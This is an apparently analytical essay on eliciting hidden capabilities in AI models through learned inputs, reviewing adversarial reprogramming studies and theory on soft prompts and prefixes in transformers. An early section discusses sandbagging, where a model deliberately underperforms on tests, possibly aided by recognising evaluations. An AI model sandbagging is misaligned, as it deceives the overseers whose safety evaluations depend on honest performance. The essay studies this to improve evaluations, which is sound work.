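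Ordinary text was enough to produce the two gains that a soft prompt could most easily have matched, which are also the oldest. Developers now train their models to follow instructions and reason at length, so a better-worded request probably makes less difference than it did for GPT-3. Recent evaluations may still miss capabilities that only a trained input would reveal, but these studies provide no direct evidence of this.

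### Accidental and deliberate gaps

All the gaps in the table appear to be accidental, apart from the refusals that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss. In the other cases, the testers used a weak prompt, left out a tool, lost part of the model's working memory or allowed too few attempts. The answer format can also cause a gap, as it did with T5.

Accidents of this kind usually leave signs in test records. A model may give the right answer in the wrong form, or spend each turn working out again something it had already understood. OpenAI's staff found the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 set-up by examining Sol's attempts. Testers can also compare their methods with what an attacker would have the resources to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that makes this comparison and includes fine-tuning and prompt optimisation among its methods. The reviewers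 wanted more detail about the resources the developer expected attackers to have.

A gap can also arise because a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. It may do so because someone trained it to, or because a low score serves a goal it has acquired. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier because the model can underperform only on tests. But a model that recognises a safety test might instead refuse more often, without sandbagging.

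Deliberate failures are harder to find because a model can make them look like ordinary mistakes. If several better prompts and tools leave a score unchanged, testers have some evidence that they haven't accidentally missed a capability, but the score may also stay the same because the model is still sandbagging. The flat cybersecurity scores of gpt-oss are more convincing than a series of failed prompts would be, because Wallace and colleagues had trained the model on similar challenges and rewarded it for succeeding.

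There is much less evidence about how far released models deliberately underperform. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about sandbagging but does not measure how much it lowers performance. Experimenters have mostly had to build the behaviour into models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models.

### Gains from new training

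A higher score after more training does not prove that the earlier score was wrong. Raw GPT-4 may have lacked some of the skills it needed for METR's tasks, and OpenAI may have taught them to it. The rise from 5% to 30% is consistent with that, but also with a model that already had the skills and only needed to learn how to act as an agent. To tell the difference, METR would have needed to know how much information about the tasks the training supplied, which excess description length is meant to measure. The low cost of fine-tuning does not show that the model already had the skills, because even a small set of examples can contain facts that are new to it.

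A text prompt can also supply part of the answer. In *STaD* (2026), models received intermediate results for problems they had failed to solve. Models that had solved between 25% and 46% of a set of hard maths problems solved more with this help. The paper uses the gains to identify which step a model was missing and does not count them as improved capability. It counts a problem as solved if any of several versions with help leads to the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts.

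The difference between a missed ability and a new one may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release a model. In its guidelines, METR advises evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, partly because people who misuse it may fine-tune it first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Redwood Research adds that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot test everything the research community might later do with them, and will have to forecast and monitor improvements.

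A developer can therefore measure a model's present abilities correctly and still choose safeguards that are too weak. This is a reason to leave a margin for future training, but it does not support the first premise.

### The evidence for the first premise

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the broad premise that changing a model's input can reveal capabilities, because the same frozen model did far better when given different input. However, that input changed at every move because the model wrote much of it while playing, whereas a soft prompt stays the same throughout the game.

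The evidence that evaluations miss enough capability to change a decision about safeguards is weak. Wallace and colleagues tested this most directly, and their much stronger elicitation did not change OpenAI's classification of gpt-oss. That result covers one model from 2025, so it does not establish whether the same is true of the far more capable agents that developers test now. Gaps of 30 points or more on a public reasoning test make it plausible that a dangerous-capability evaluation could be wrong by enough to matter, especially if its software leaves out something the model has in ordinary use.

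Evaluators can fix that fault without learned inputs by testing a model with the same memory, tools and settings that its users have. Learned inputs would be most useful for the remaining gaps, including any that a model creates by holding back.

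## Giving frozen networks new tasks through their input

The second premise in the argument for learned inputs is that they reach behaviour that hand-written prompts do not. Some of the clearest evidence for it comes from reprogramming, which researchers first tried on image classifiers. These networks take a picture and return a label. They accept no instructions, and nobody would know how to draw a picture that made one count squares. In 2018, three researchers at Google Brain used training to find such pictures.

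### A trained frame around a small image

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, gave new tasks to six networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. One task was to count the white squares in an image 36 pixels wide, which contained between one and ten. The researchers put this image in the centre of a picture 299 pixels wide and filled the rest with trained pixel values. The frozen network gave a probability to each of its 1,000 labels, as it would for a photograph. A fixed table then turned the first ten labels into numbers, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

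The formula for the frame is

*P* = tanh(*W* ⊙ *M*).

*W* is a grid of trained numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *M* is a mask, with zeros where the small image goes and ones everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1, which is the range of pixel values the networks expect. If *X* is the small image on a blank background of full size, the combined picture is

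*X′* = *X* + *P*.

Training looks for the *W* that minimises

−log Pr(*h*(*y*) | *X′*) + λ‖*W*‖²,

where *y* is the correct answer and *h*(*y*) is the ImageNet label that stands for it. The first term is large when the network gives that label a low probability. The second adds up the squares of all the numbers in *W*, and λ sets how much they count, which discourages a frame that fits the training images too closely. Training changes only *W*.

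For a handwritten digit 28 pixels wide, the frame contains 299 × 299 × 3 − 28 × 28 × 3 = 265,851 trained numbers, about four times as many as the 16-token soft prompt discussed earlier. The same frame surrounds every image, so it cannot contain the answer for a particular new image, but it has room for a lot of information about the task.

Later researchers kept this basic approach. The survey *Model Reprogramming* (Chen, 2022) describes it as adding an input transformation and an output mapping to a frozen model. For images, the learned pattern can surround the picture or lie on top of it, which *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) calls padding and watermarking, respectively. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) treats soft prompts and even ordinary instructions as cases of the same approach.

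### Why a linear model would not work

Elsayed and colleagues use a short example to show that reprogramming depends on the network being non-linear. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Split its input into two parts, the data *x* and the trained program θ, and split its weights to match, into *v* and *u*. The output is

*v*·*x* + *u*·θ.

After training, θ is the same for every input, so *u*·θ is a constant. If it equals 15, every output goes up by 15. This can push the model towards giving the same answer for every input, but the program doesn't change how the model processes the data, so an input that scored six more than another still scores six more.

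The program can change which computations a non-linear network applies to the data. For example, a toy network might output max(0, *x* + *a*) − max(0, *x* + *b*), where *x* lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets *a* and *b*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = −100, the second term is always zero and the output is *x*. With *a* = −100 and *b* = 0, the output is −*x*, so the input that scored highest now scores lowest. The same weights can compute both functions, and the program selects which one.

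This toy network arguably already had both abilities. That is less clear for an ImageNet classifier, which has millions of weights. A program with 265,851 numbers can combine the classifier's units in so many ways that "selecting" a function may amount to building one.

### What the frames achieved

The six reprogrammed networks counted squares correctly in 97.6% to 99.99% of 100,000 test images. They correctly classified 95.0% to 97.5% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 58.6% to 69.1% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing would score 10%. Accuracy on the digits and photographs used for training was at most four percentage points higher, so the frames had not simply memorised examples.

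The CIFAR-10 scores are the lowest even though this task is the closest to what the networks were trained to do. On ImageNet, the same networks pick the right label out of 1,000 for 76% to 80% of photographs. Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether a better frame existed that training had failed to find. The output table may also have been a poor match, since a fixed assignment can ignore which labels a network already tends to give each kind of picture. In a later study of medical images, choosing labels based on the network's initial responses raised scores by roughly three to five points.

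The researchers then scrambled the pixels of the digits, which removed any resemblance to photographs. Accuracy was 96.8% to 97.2%, and four of the six networks did better than on normal digits. This rules out the explanation that the networks could read normal digits because digits have edges and curves like those in photographs. Training on photographs still seems to help, since most of the untrained networks that Elsayed and colleagues tried did far worse on normal digits. However, *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* proves that training can also make reprogramming fail in some small networks.

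The scrambled digits are a poor example of a latent capability. The researchers chose the scrambling after other people had trained the networks, so the weights could not contain knowledge of what a scrambled seven looks like. That knowledge had to come from the labelled examples used to train the frame, and the network supplied general-purpose computation.

Frames also worked, with lower accuracy, when they were much smaller or nearly invisible. A network trained to resist misleading changes to its input still classified 97.5% of normal digits correctly with a frame. The original motive for this research was security. Elsayed and colleagues worried that someone might get free computing for a purpose the provider would not allow, such as using a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs.

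### Image classifiers for text and DNA

Words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts, so *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) instead replaced the words of the new task with words from the original model's vocabulary. Some of the same researchers later avoided the problem by turning text into images.

In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues trained a small square of pixels for each token. To classify a sentence, they laid its tokens' squares side by side in a picture 384 pixels wide and gave the picture to a frozen ImageNet classifier. They assigned ten ImageNet labels to each possible answer and used the highest of the ten labels' scores as the answer's score.

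One task was to find splice junctions, the places in DNA where a coding stretch meets a non-coding one. Each sequence had 60 bases, and the answer was one of two kinds of junction or neither. By the researchers' rule for choosing sizes, each square would be 48 pixels wide, which gives 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 trained numbers for each of the four bases, or about 28,000 in total. A Vision Transformer, an image network with 86.9 million weights, scored 95.3% with this input. The best network they trained from scratch on the same data scored 93.3%, a difference of about ten sequences in a test set of only 490.

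A second DNA task was to predict whether a stretch of 500 bases wraps around a particular protein. The reprogrammed transformer scored 82.6%, the best network trained from scratch scored 86.8%, and a much simpler method that counts short runs of bases scored 78.9%.

The DNA results are more informative about the frozen network than the text results. In the splice task, counting individual bases gave only 51.4% accuracy, so a good classifier has to use their order. Each base's square of pixels has no information about neighbouring bases, so the frozen network had to combine the squares. For film reviews, counting words is enough to classify 88.5% correctly, and a reprogrammed image network, EfficientNet-B4, scored 87.3%. Its input mapping had at least 768 trained numbers per word, or 7.7 million for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so the squares themselves could have recorded which words are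 favourable.

Neekhara and colleagues also trained the output mapping in one experiment, where the task was to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. The attacker could see only ten ImageNet labels and used a table of 140 trained weights (14 × 10) to convert them into topics. The transformer scored 98.0%, almost the same as the best network trained from scratch, but word counts alone gave 97.2%.

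### Medical images and models behind an interface

Both groups that reprogrammed image classifiers computed gradients through the frozen model. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, trained frames using only a model's inputs and outputs. They add a small random change to the trained numbers, measure how the loss changes, and infer how steep the loss is in that direction. If *f*(*W*) is the loss, *U* is a random direction of length one, *d* is the number of input dimensions and β is a small step, one estimate of the gradient is

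*d* × [*f*(*W* + β*U*) − *f*(*W*)] / β × *U*.

The program averages *q* such estimates before it updates *W*. With *q* = 25, it queries the model 26 times each time it uses a training example.

In one task, the model had to identify which of 1,034 people had autism, using data from their brain scans. Each scan became a 200 × 200 grid inside a frame of about 148,000 trained numbers. Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, scored 72.3% when the researchers used gradients and 70.1% when they did not. The best earlier method scored 69.4%. Fine-tuning the same network gave 52.1%, barely better than chance.

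This large apparent advantage over fine-tuning rests on a weak comparison, because Tsai and colleagues followed a standard online tutorial for fine-tuning. A more careful attempt might have done far better than 52.1%, since another method had reached 69.4% on the same data. On a second task, grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, ResNet 50 scored 80.5% with a frame and 76.6% with the researchers' own fine-tuning. The best published result for a single model, 81.4%, came from fine-tuning the same kind of network with specially designed additions to the training data. On skin lesions, a reprogrammed ResNet 50 scored 82.1%, higher than the best published result of 78.7%, which also used fine-tuning.

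Tsai and colleagues also reprogrammed commercial services. Clarifai's content-moderation model has five labels, such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". They trained an input that made it classify the autism data with 67.3% accuracy, using 23,800 queries that cost $23.04. For the retina photographs, they spent $31.68 and reached 72.8% accuracy, slightly less than the 73.4% that a ResNet 50 reached when trained from scratch on twice as many examples.

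These experiments show that an attacker without the weights can train an input cheaply. But the attacker could submit any pixel values and see a confidence score for every label, which a text-only chat service does not allow.

### A speech model for time series

*Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) applied the same approach to sound. It took a frozen model that recognises 35 spoken words, with 200,000 to 300,000 weights, and used it to classify time series such as heartbeats and sensor readings. The researchers placed one or more copies of a time series in an input made for about a second of speech, and trained roughly 16,000 numbers to fill the gaps. They assigned words to answers at random, so "yes", "no", "up" and "down" might together mean a normal heartbeat.

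The reprogrammed model beat the best published result on 13 of 30 datasets, matched it on 6 and did worse on 11. Its average accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 88.0% for the best published results. The comparison was demanding because the best result for each dataset could come from a different method.

Fine-tuning the same speech model gave an average accuracy of only 57.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data, but a fault in the fine-tuning set-up probably contributed too. On a dataset with seven classes, the fine-tuned model scored 9.5%, below the 14.3% expected from random guessing, while the reprogrammed model scored 100%. The result therefore does little to show whether an evaluator who can fine-tune a model properly would gain anything from a learned input.

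### Language models for proteins and forecasts

Chen's survey also covers language models that researchers have reused for chemistry and biology. Vinod, Chen and Das gave BERT, an early language model from Google, sequences of chemical building blocks instead of English. They used a matrix with many zeros to combine the embeddings of English tokens into embeddings for the new tokens. According to the survey, the matrix has as many rows and columns as there are numbers in an embedding, which would be about 590,000 entries for the standard BERT. Training adjusted this matrix and an output mapping. With limited data, the system outperformed models trained from scratch at tasks such as predicting toxicity. Melnyk and colleagues extended the idea to filling gaps in antibody sequences.

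Chen is an author of both the survey and the medical, speech and protein studies it describes favourably, so the survey is not an independent check on them.

Time-LLM (Jin et al., 2024) predicts future values instead of choosing a label. It converts short stretches of a time series into mixtures of word embeddings, passes them through a frozen Llama model, and produces the forecast with a trained output layer. The conversion and the output layer can learn a lot about time series by themselves, and other researchers have since tested whether systems like this need the language model at all.

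### When reprogramming should work

Yang and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation for these successes, which Chen's survey repeats. It says that

target error ≤ source error + 2√*K* × *W*₁.

The source error is the frozen model's average error on its original task, and *K* is the number of labels in that task. *W*₁, the Wasserstein distance, compares the model's scores for its original inputs with its scores for the reprogrammed ones. If each set of scores is a cloud of points, *W*₁ is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Reprogramming should therefore work well when the model is accurate on its original task and the learned input makes the new data produce scores similar to those for the original inputs.

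The bound does not give a useful number for the speech model. Error here is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, which is at most √2, or about 1.41. The bound is about 22 with 35 labels, a source loss of 0.17 and the average distance of 1.83 that Yang and colleagues estimated. They used a related measure that is quicker to compute, but a better estimate would be unlikely to bring the bound below 1.41. They did find that the average distance fell during training along with the error, and that the better of their two speech models had a slightly smaller average distance.

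The inequality itself also needs a further condition. Suppose the new task uses the same recordings as the old one, but a coin toss decides which of two labels each recording gets. The two clouds of scores are identical without any learned input, so *W*₁ is zero and the bound implies that the new error is no larger than the old one, even though no model can predict coin tosses. The condition must guarantee that the right answers go with the right points, which matching the clouds does not ensure.

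*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) gives a bound with three terms on the error that remains even with unlimited data. Two resemble the earlier terms, covering the frozen model's mistakes and how those mistakes change on reprogrammed inputs. The third, missing before, measures how often the best answers to the original task, after relabelling, disagree with the best answers to the new one.

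They test the theory on networks that had learned to recognise upright digits. The new task is to say whether a digit turned on its side is odd or even, and the network outputs only the digit it has chosen. The learned input is a choice among four rotations, and the learned output is a table that marks each of the ten digits as odd or even. With both, one network misclassified 0.6% of new images after 50 training examples. Without the rotation, the error was 35.4% even with 3,200 examples, because the network confused sideways digits with one another and no relabelling could separate them. With the rotation but a simpler output rule, the error was 33.5%.

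This is a much better example of a latent capability than the scrambled digits. The learned parts contain at most 12 bits, two to choose the rotation and ten to fill in the table. Twelve bits are too few to describe what handwritten digits look like, so that knowledge must have come from the network.

Ye and colleagues also show that the number of examples needed to guarantee a good result grows with the number of trained values in the input and the flexibility of the output mapping. For a frame with 265,851 trained values, this guarantee would require far more than the 60,000 training digits in MNIST. The frames still worked on new digits, so the theory does not yet explain why such large learned inputs generalise.

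Chen describes another explanation, by Zheng and colleagues, based on how the pattern is trained. The same learned pattern is applied to every input. If most examples would benefit from making a pixel brighter, their gradients add up, but if half would benefit from making it darker, they cancel. Under this explanation, reprogramming should be easier when the gradients for different examples point in similar directions and when the input has more dimensions to adjust.

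### Which part did the learning

A reprogrammed model's score reflects contributions from the frozen model, the learned input and the output mapping. All the frozen models in the table had already been trained on their original tasks.

| Study | Frozen model and new task | Learned input | Output mapping | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Inception V3, handwritten digits | 265,851 numbers | Fixed | 97.5% | 10% by guessing |
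| Neekhara and colleagues | Vision Transformer, splice junctions in DNA | About 28,000 numbers | Fixed | 95.3% | 93.3%, best network trained from scratch |
| Tsai and colleagues | Inception V3, autism from brain scans | About 148,000 numbers | Fixed | 72.3% with gradients, 70.1% without | 69.4%, best earlier method |
| Yang and colleagues | Speech model, 30 time-series datasets | About 16,000 numbers | Fixed | 89.4% on average | 88.0%, average of best published results |
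| Ye and colleagues | Digit classifier, odd or even sideways digits | One of four rotations | Trained table with ten entries | 99.4% | 64.6% without the rotation |

A fixed output mapping cannot have learned the task. But many systems train a layer that converts the frozen model's scores into answers, and Chen's definition also allows this layer to use the model's internal values. The trained input may then do very little. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) describes a method for images that leaves the input pattern at its starting values, runs the labelled examples through the frozen network once, and builds a classifier from the responses. The paper presents this as a strong baseline for methods that often train an input pattern for hundreds of passes through the data. In these cases, the network's responses already distinguished the new classes, and the main difficulty was converting those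 responses into answers.

Some studies also change the model itself. Chen lists work by Yen and colleagues, who combined reprogramming with fine-tuning to recognise spoken commands from limited data, and by Hung and colleagues, who did the same to classify musical genres. Lu and colleagues reused a trained transformer for various tasks, but also trained the settings that rescale numbers inside its layers. These methods are not input-only, so their results could depend on the changed weights. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) also distinguishes reprogramming from learned prompts that can be placed anywhere in a model.

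### How far these tasks are from dangerous ones

The reprogramming studies support the second premise for classifiers, since no one could have written by hand the frames that made image networks count squares. They provide much less evidence about dangerous capabilities. Most of the tasks end in a single choice from a short list, whereas a cyberattack may require a long series of correct decisions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. If a learned input made a model right 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps, the model would complete all 20 only 36% of the time.

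Elsayed and colleagues suggested that reprogramming might extend to longer computations if an attacker could find inputs that make a network with memory perform simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, and then combine these operations into a larger program. This was a proposal for future work, and their experiments used only image classifiers.

Chen expects reprogramming to work when the original task is more complex than the new one, as recognising 1,000 kinds of object is more complex than counting up to ten, but warns that it may not work when the new task is more complex. This is also a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test tasks near the limit of what a model can do, where the model may have no harder skill for a learned input to redirect.

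## What a learned prefix can change inside a transformer

The image classifiers in the reprogramming experiments output a single label, but language models write long answers. Following a trained input through a model's layers helps in judging what it could bring out. Most language models are transformers, in which text positions exchange information through a step called attention. Vectors placed before a text can influence it only through attention, and researchers have used this fact to prove limits on what such vectors can do in some transformers. Others have proved that, in different transformers, the right vectors can make the model compute almost anything.

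### Training the vectors

As described earlier, training changes only the vectors of a soft prompt *P*. If *xₙ* is an embedded question and *yₙ* is its correct answer, the aim is to minimise the average of

−log Pr(*yₙ* | [*P*; *xₙ*])

over all the examples. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained six vectors for a small transformer in 1,000 updates, each based on 256 examples.

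This procedure does not constrain the vectors to stay close to the embeddings of real words. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang, Chauhan and colleagues trained a soft prompt for a LLaMA model with seven billion weights. The prompt's spectral norm, a measure of how large its numbers are, kept rising until the loss levelled off.

Lester and colleagues found in 2021 that soft prompts caught up with full fine-tuning as T5 models grew. This result does not explain why size helps, but the reason may be that a larger model has more skills for a prompt to select.

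### One attention layer

A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The attention block contains one or more heads that work in parallel. For each position *i*, a head computes a score for every position *j* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

*Aᵢⱼ* = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(scoreᵢᵣ).

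The head's output for position *i* is a weighted average,

*tᵢ* = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼvⱼ*,

where *vⱼ* is a vector that the head computes from position *j*, called its value.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when one trained vector goes in front of the text. The new vector has its own score, which adds a term to the sum at the bottom of the fraction. The scores between positions in the text stay the same. If the prefix takes a share α*ᵢ* of the weight at position *i*, all the other weights shrink by the same factor:

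*A′ᵢⱼ* = (1 − α*ᵢ*) *Aᵢⱼ*.

The new output is

*t′ᵢ* = α*ᵢv₀* + (1 − α*ᵢ*) *tᵢ*,

where *v₀* is the value of the prefix.

For example, suppose a head gives two words weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because the exponentials of their scores are 7 and 3. A prefix whose exponential is 10 takes half the total weight. The words now get 7/20 = 0.35 and 3/20 = 0.15, still in a ratio of 7 to 3. If the words' values are the single numbers 10 and 0, the output without the prefix is 7. With a prefix whose value is −4, the output is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 7 = 1.5.

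The prefix has changed the output a lot, but no prefix can make this head give the second word more weight than the first. Fine-tuning can do this because it changes the matrices that produce the scores. The prefix's value is also the same for every text, so the text determines only how much of that value the head adds.

With several prefix vectors, the head adds a mixture of their values. This mixture can vary with the text, though in practice it may vary very little. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, classify emotions. In the first layer, each vector's share of the prefix's attention weight was nearly constant across all texts, so the ten vectors acted almost like one. In the third layer, three of the ten shares varied widely, so the model made fuller use of the vectors.

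These limits also apply to soft prompts and ordinary text prompts, because prefix tuning can reproduce the effect of either. They may not apply to a soft prompt placed after the text, because its vectors can take in information from the text as they pass through the layers.

### Later layers

The prefix shifts the first layer's outputs, which changes the attention scores in the second layer. Petrov and colleagues analysed a simplified case with no MLP between the two layers. Suppose the prefix takes the same share α of the attention at every position. Each input to the second layer is then a mixture of the prefix's value and the input without the prefix. The score for positions *i* and *j* multiplies two of these mixtures, which gives four terms: a constant, a term that depends only on *i*, a term that depends only on *j*, and the original score multiplied by (1 − α)².

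The first two terms are the same for every *j*, so they cancel when the head turns scores into weights. The third can raise or lower a position's weight depending on its content. For example, if the original second-layer weights on two words are 0.7 and 0.3, their scores differ by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If α is one half, that difference shrinks to about 0.21. If the third term then lowers the first word's score by 1 relative to the second's, the weights become about 0.31 and 0.69. A prefix can therefore reverse an attention pattern one layer later.

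A learned prefix still cannot add a new way of comparing two positions, because the only term that depends on the content of both is a scaled-down copy of the original score. This could matter for a task such as finding other copies of a number in a list, if the model never learned to make that comparison. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes remain less flexible than fine-tuning in deeper models, but do not prove exactly how much less.

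### Experiments on small transformers

Experiments tested these ideas on transformers trained from scratch, mostly on short lists of digits. One model, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort lists in ascending order and got 91% of them completely right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but it could no longer sort in ascending order. With a one-vector prefix instead of fine-tuning, the model scored 0% on descending order, because the head had learned to give the smallest numbers the most weight at the start of the answer and the prefix could not change that.

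A second model had one layer and four heads. Its training data contained four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two to every number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model scored about 25% on each. With a one-vector prefix trained for a particular task, it scored between 90% and 98% on that task.

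The model's activations help explain this. The attention block's outputs clustered by task when the model had a prefix, but without one they did not show which task the model was about to do. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention block was probably working on all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix's shift made the MLP select one. Choosing one of four tasks takes only two bits, so the prefix had to supply very little information to elicit this latent capability.

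Prefixes could also combine skills. With a 12-vector prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort a list in ascending order and then add one to each number. It was right 93% of the time, though its original training did not include that combination. But with a prefix of the same length, the model scored only 1% on the double histogram task, which replaces each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A transformer with two layers and two heads can solve this task exactly, so it is not hard for transformers in general.

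In a four-layer model trained on the same tasks, LoRA reached 92% on the double histogram, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. The prefix therefore did not fail mainly because of its size. The researchers applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so neither method changed the matrices that compute attention scores. LoRA could change how the model processed each number in the list between attention layers, whereas the prefix only supplied vectors that were the same for every list.

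Petrov and colleagues also tested memorisation. After a four-layer model had learned to translate 4,921 English words into German with 99.3% accuracy, they tried to make it translate the same words into Spanish. LoRA reached 94.8% accuracy with 66,780 trained numbers. A 66-vector prefix with slightly more trained numbers (67,584) reached only 0.18%, or about ten words, such as "solar", that are the same in both languages.

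All of these are toy models, and the memorisation result does not carry over well to large ones. Petrov and colleagues predicted that examples in a prompt would probably fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from Kalamang into English, but their prefix gave a frozen Llama model much of its knowledge of Kalamang. Kuratov and colleagues stored more than 1,500 tokens of text in a single vector. This difference probably arises because large language models learn during training to find and use information from earlier in their input. The toy translator's training did not require that skill, so a prefix could not use it.

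### A lookup table in one vector

With suitable weights, a single vector can do much more. Petrov and colleagues designed a transformer that can follow any table of answers stored in one soft token. Suppose its vocabulary has four tokens, numbered 0 to 3, and it should answer 0 with 2, 1 with 0, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. Dividing each answer by four gives the vector

(0.5, 0, 0.75, 0.25).

If the user sends token 2, the attention layer adds 1 to the third entry, which becomes 1.75. The following layers subtract 1 from every entry, replace negative numbers with zero and add up the entries. The sum is 0.75, which the last layer converts into token 3, the correct answer.

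There are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables, and one soft token can encode any of them, while one ordinary token could select at most four. The attention pattern never has to change, because the model only needs to read the table and the user's token. But this transformer's embeddings have one entry for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the Llama model that Kuratov and colleagues used has 4,096 entries per embedding and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The example is also a clear case of an installed capability, since the prompt contains every answer and the model only looks up the right one.

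Other researchers have designed transformers that are universal approximators, meaning that with the right prompt they can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired. Wang and colleagues did this for functions whose outputs change at a limited rate. They rounded the inputs and outputs to points on a grid, which left a finite number of functions, and designed a transformer that can compute any of them, depending on the prompt.

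With one input and one output, each rounded to ten levels, there are 10¹⁰ possible functions. Selecting one takes about 33 bits, the same as listing its ten outputs. If a model can already compute every one of these functions, a prompt that selects one contains as much information as a prompt that defines it from scratch.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, show that much smaller transformers are enough, since a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens needed by changing the activation function (the non-linear step inside the MLP) in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the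 right prompt.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

The universality theorems show that there is a transformer with a prompt for each function in a class. The negative results show that, for a given transformer, some functions have no prompt that works. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, says the universality result is about pre-trained models. This is misleading because the weights were chosen to make the proof work, and ordinary training may never produce anything similar.

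The prompts can also be far too long to use. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) examined a construction by Hu and colleagues that can memorise any small dataset. They calculated that memorising just two pairs of short inputs and outputs would require a prompt length of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰.

Wang and colleagues also proved that prompts have limits. For a transformer with one layer and one head, under fairly mild conditions, they constructed two examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce together. Both inputs end in the same token, so the prompt pushes the output at that position in the same direction for both, although the size of the push can differ. If the two correct answers require pushes in incompatible directions, no prompt can produce both. In their experiments, lengthening the prompt stopped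 reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning the MLP or applying LoRA to it removed almost all of the error. Meyer and colleagues extended the proof to one-layer transformers with several heads and to answers that only need to be approximately right.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that prompt vectors can make a transformer with one attention layer approximate a desired function for almost any weights, even random ones. The transformer receives a single input vector *x*, and each prompt vector stores one sample of the function, a point *xᵢ* and its value *yᵢ*. The attention weight on a prompt vector is largest when *x* is close to *xᵢ*, so the output is an average of the values stored for nearby points. For instance, the prompt could store 24 hourly readings to predict temperature from the time of day.

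This is consistent with the limits on attention, because the input is a single vector and there is no attention pattern over a longer text to change. The prompt receives nearly all of the attention weight, and the input only determines which prompt vectors receive the most. The number of prompt vectors needed grows quickly with the number of independent dimensions in the input. By Hsu and Lai's formula, halving the average squared error for a typical smooth function takes about three times as many prompt vectors if the input has one dimension, but 64 times as many if it has ten.

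### Limits on memory and on text prompts

Meyer and colleagues also concluded that, for any transformer, the number of arbitrary input–output pairs it can memorise from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. They derived this limit by grouping possible prompts similar enough to produce nearly the same outputs, then comparing the number of groups with the number of possible sets of answers. The limit agrees with Kuratov and colleagues' finding that capacity was almost proportional to the number of vectors.

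There is also a limit on the number of pairs, however long the prompt is. This limit is far too high to explain why models do worse with very long inputs, although Meyer and colleagues present it as a formal explanation. For embeddings of width 4,096, their formula gives a limit of more than 10¹²⁰⁰ pairs, even if the model's outputs are not very sensitive to its inputs.

One trained soft token can make LLaMA produce outputs that no single ordinary token can. Petrov and colleagues tried each of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By training a single soft token instead, they produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences. This comparison covers only one-token prompts, though, and two ordinary tokens already allow about a billion prompts.

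A longer text prompt can make up for much of the difference in capacity. About 62,000 tokens of text have the same capacity as the 16-token soft prompt described earlier. Meyer and colleagues' results imply that the advantage of soft prompts over text grows at most linearly with prompt length.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. They did not prove that finding the best soft prompt is easier, although soft prompts can be trained with gradients.

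Yu and colleagues also showed that a text prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the later parts of the answer. This is partly because there are far fewer ten-token prompts than 100-token answers. However, most 100-token sequences are nonsense, and a short instruction can be enough to elicit a skill the model already has.

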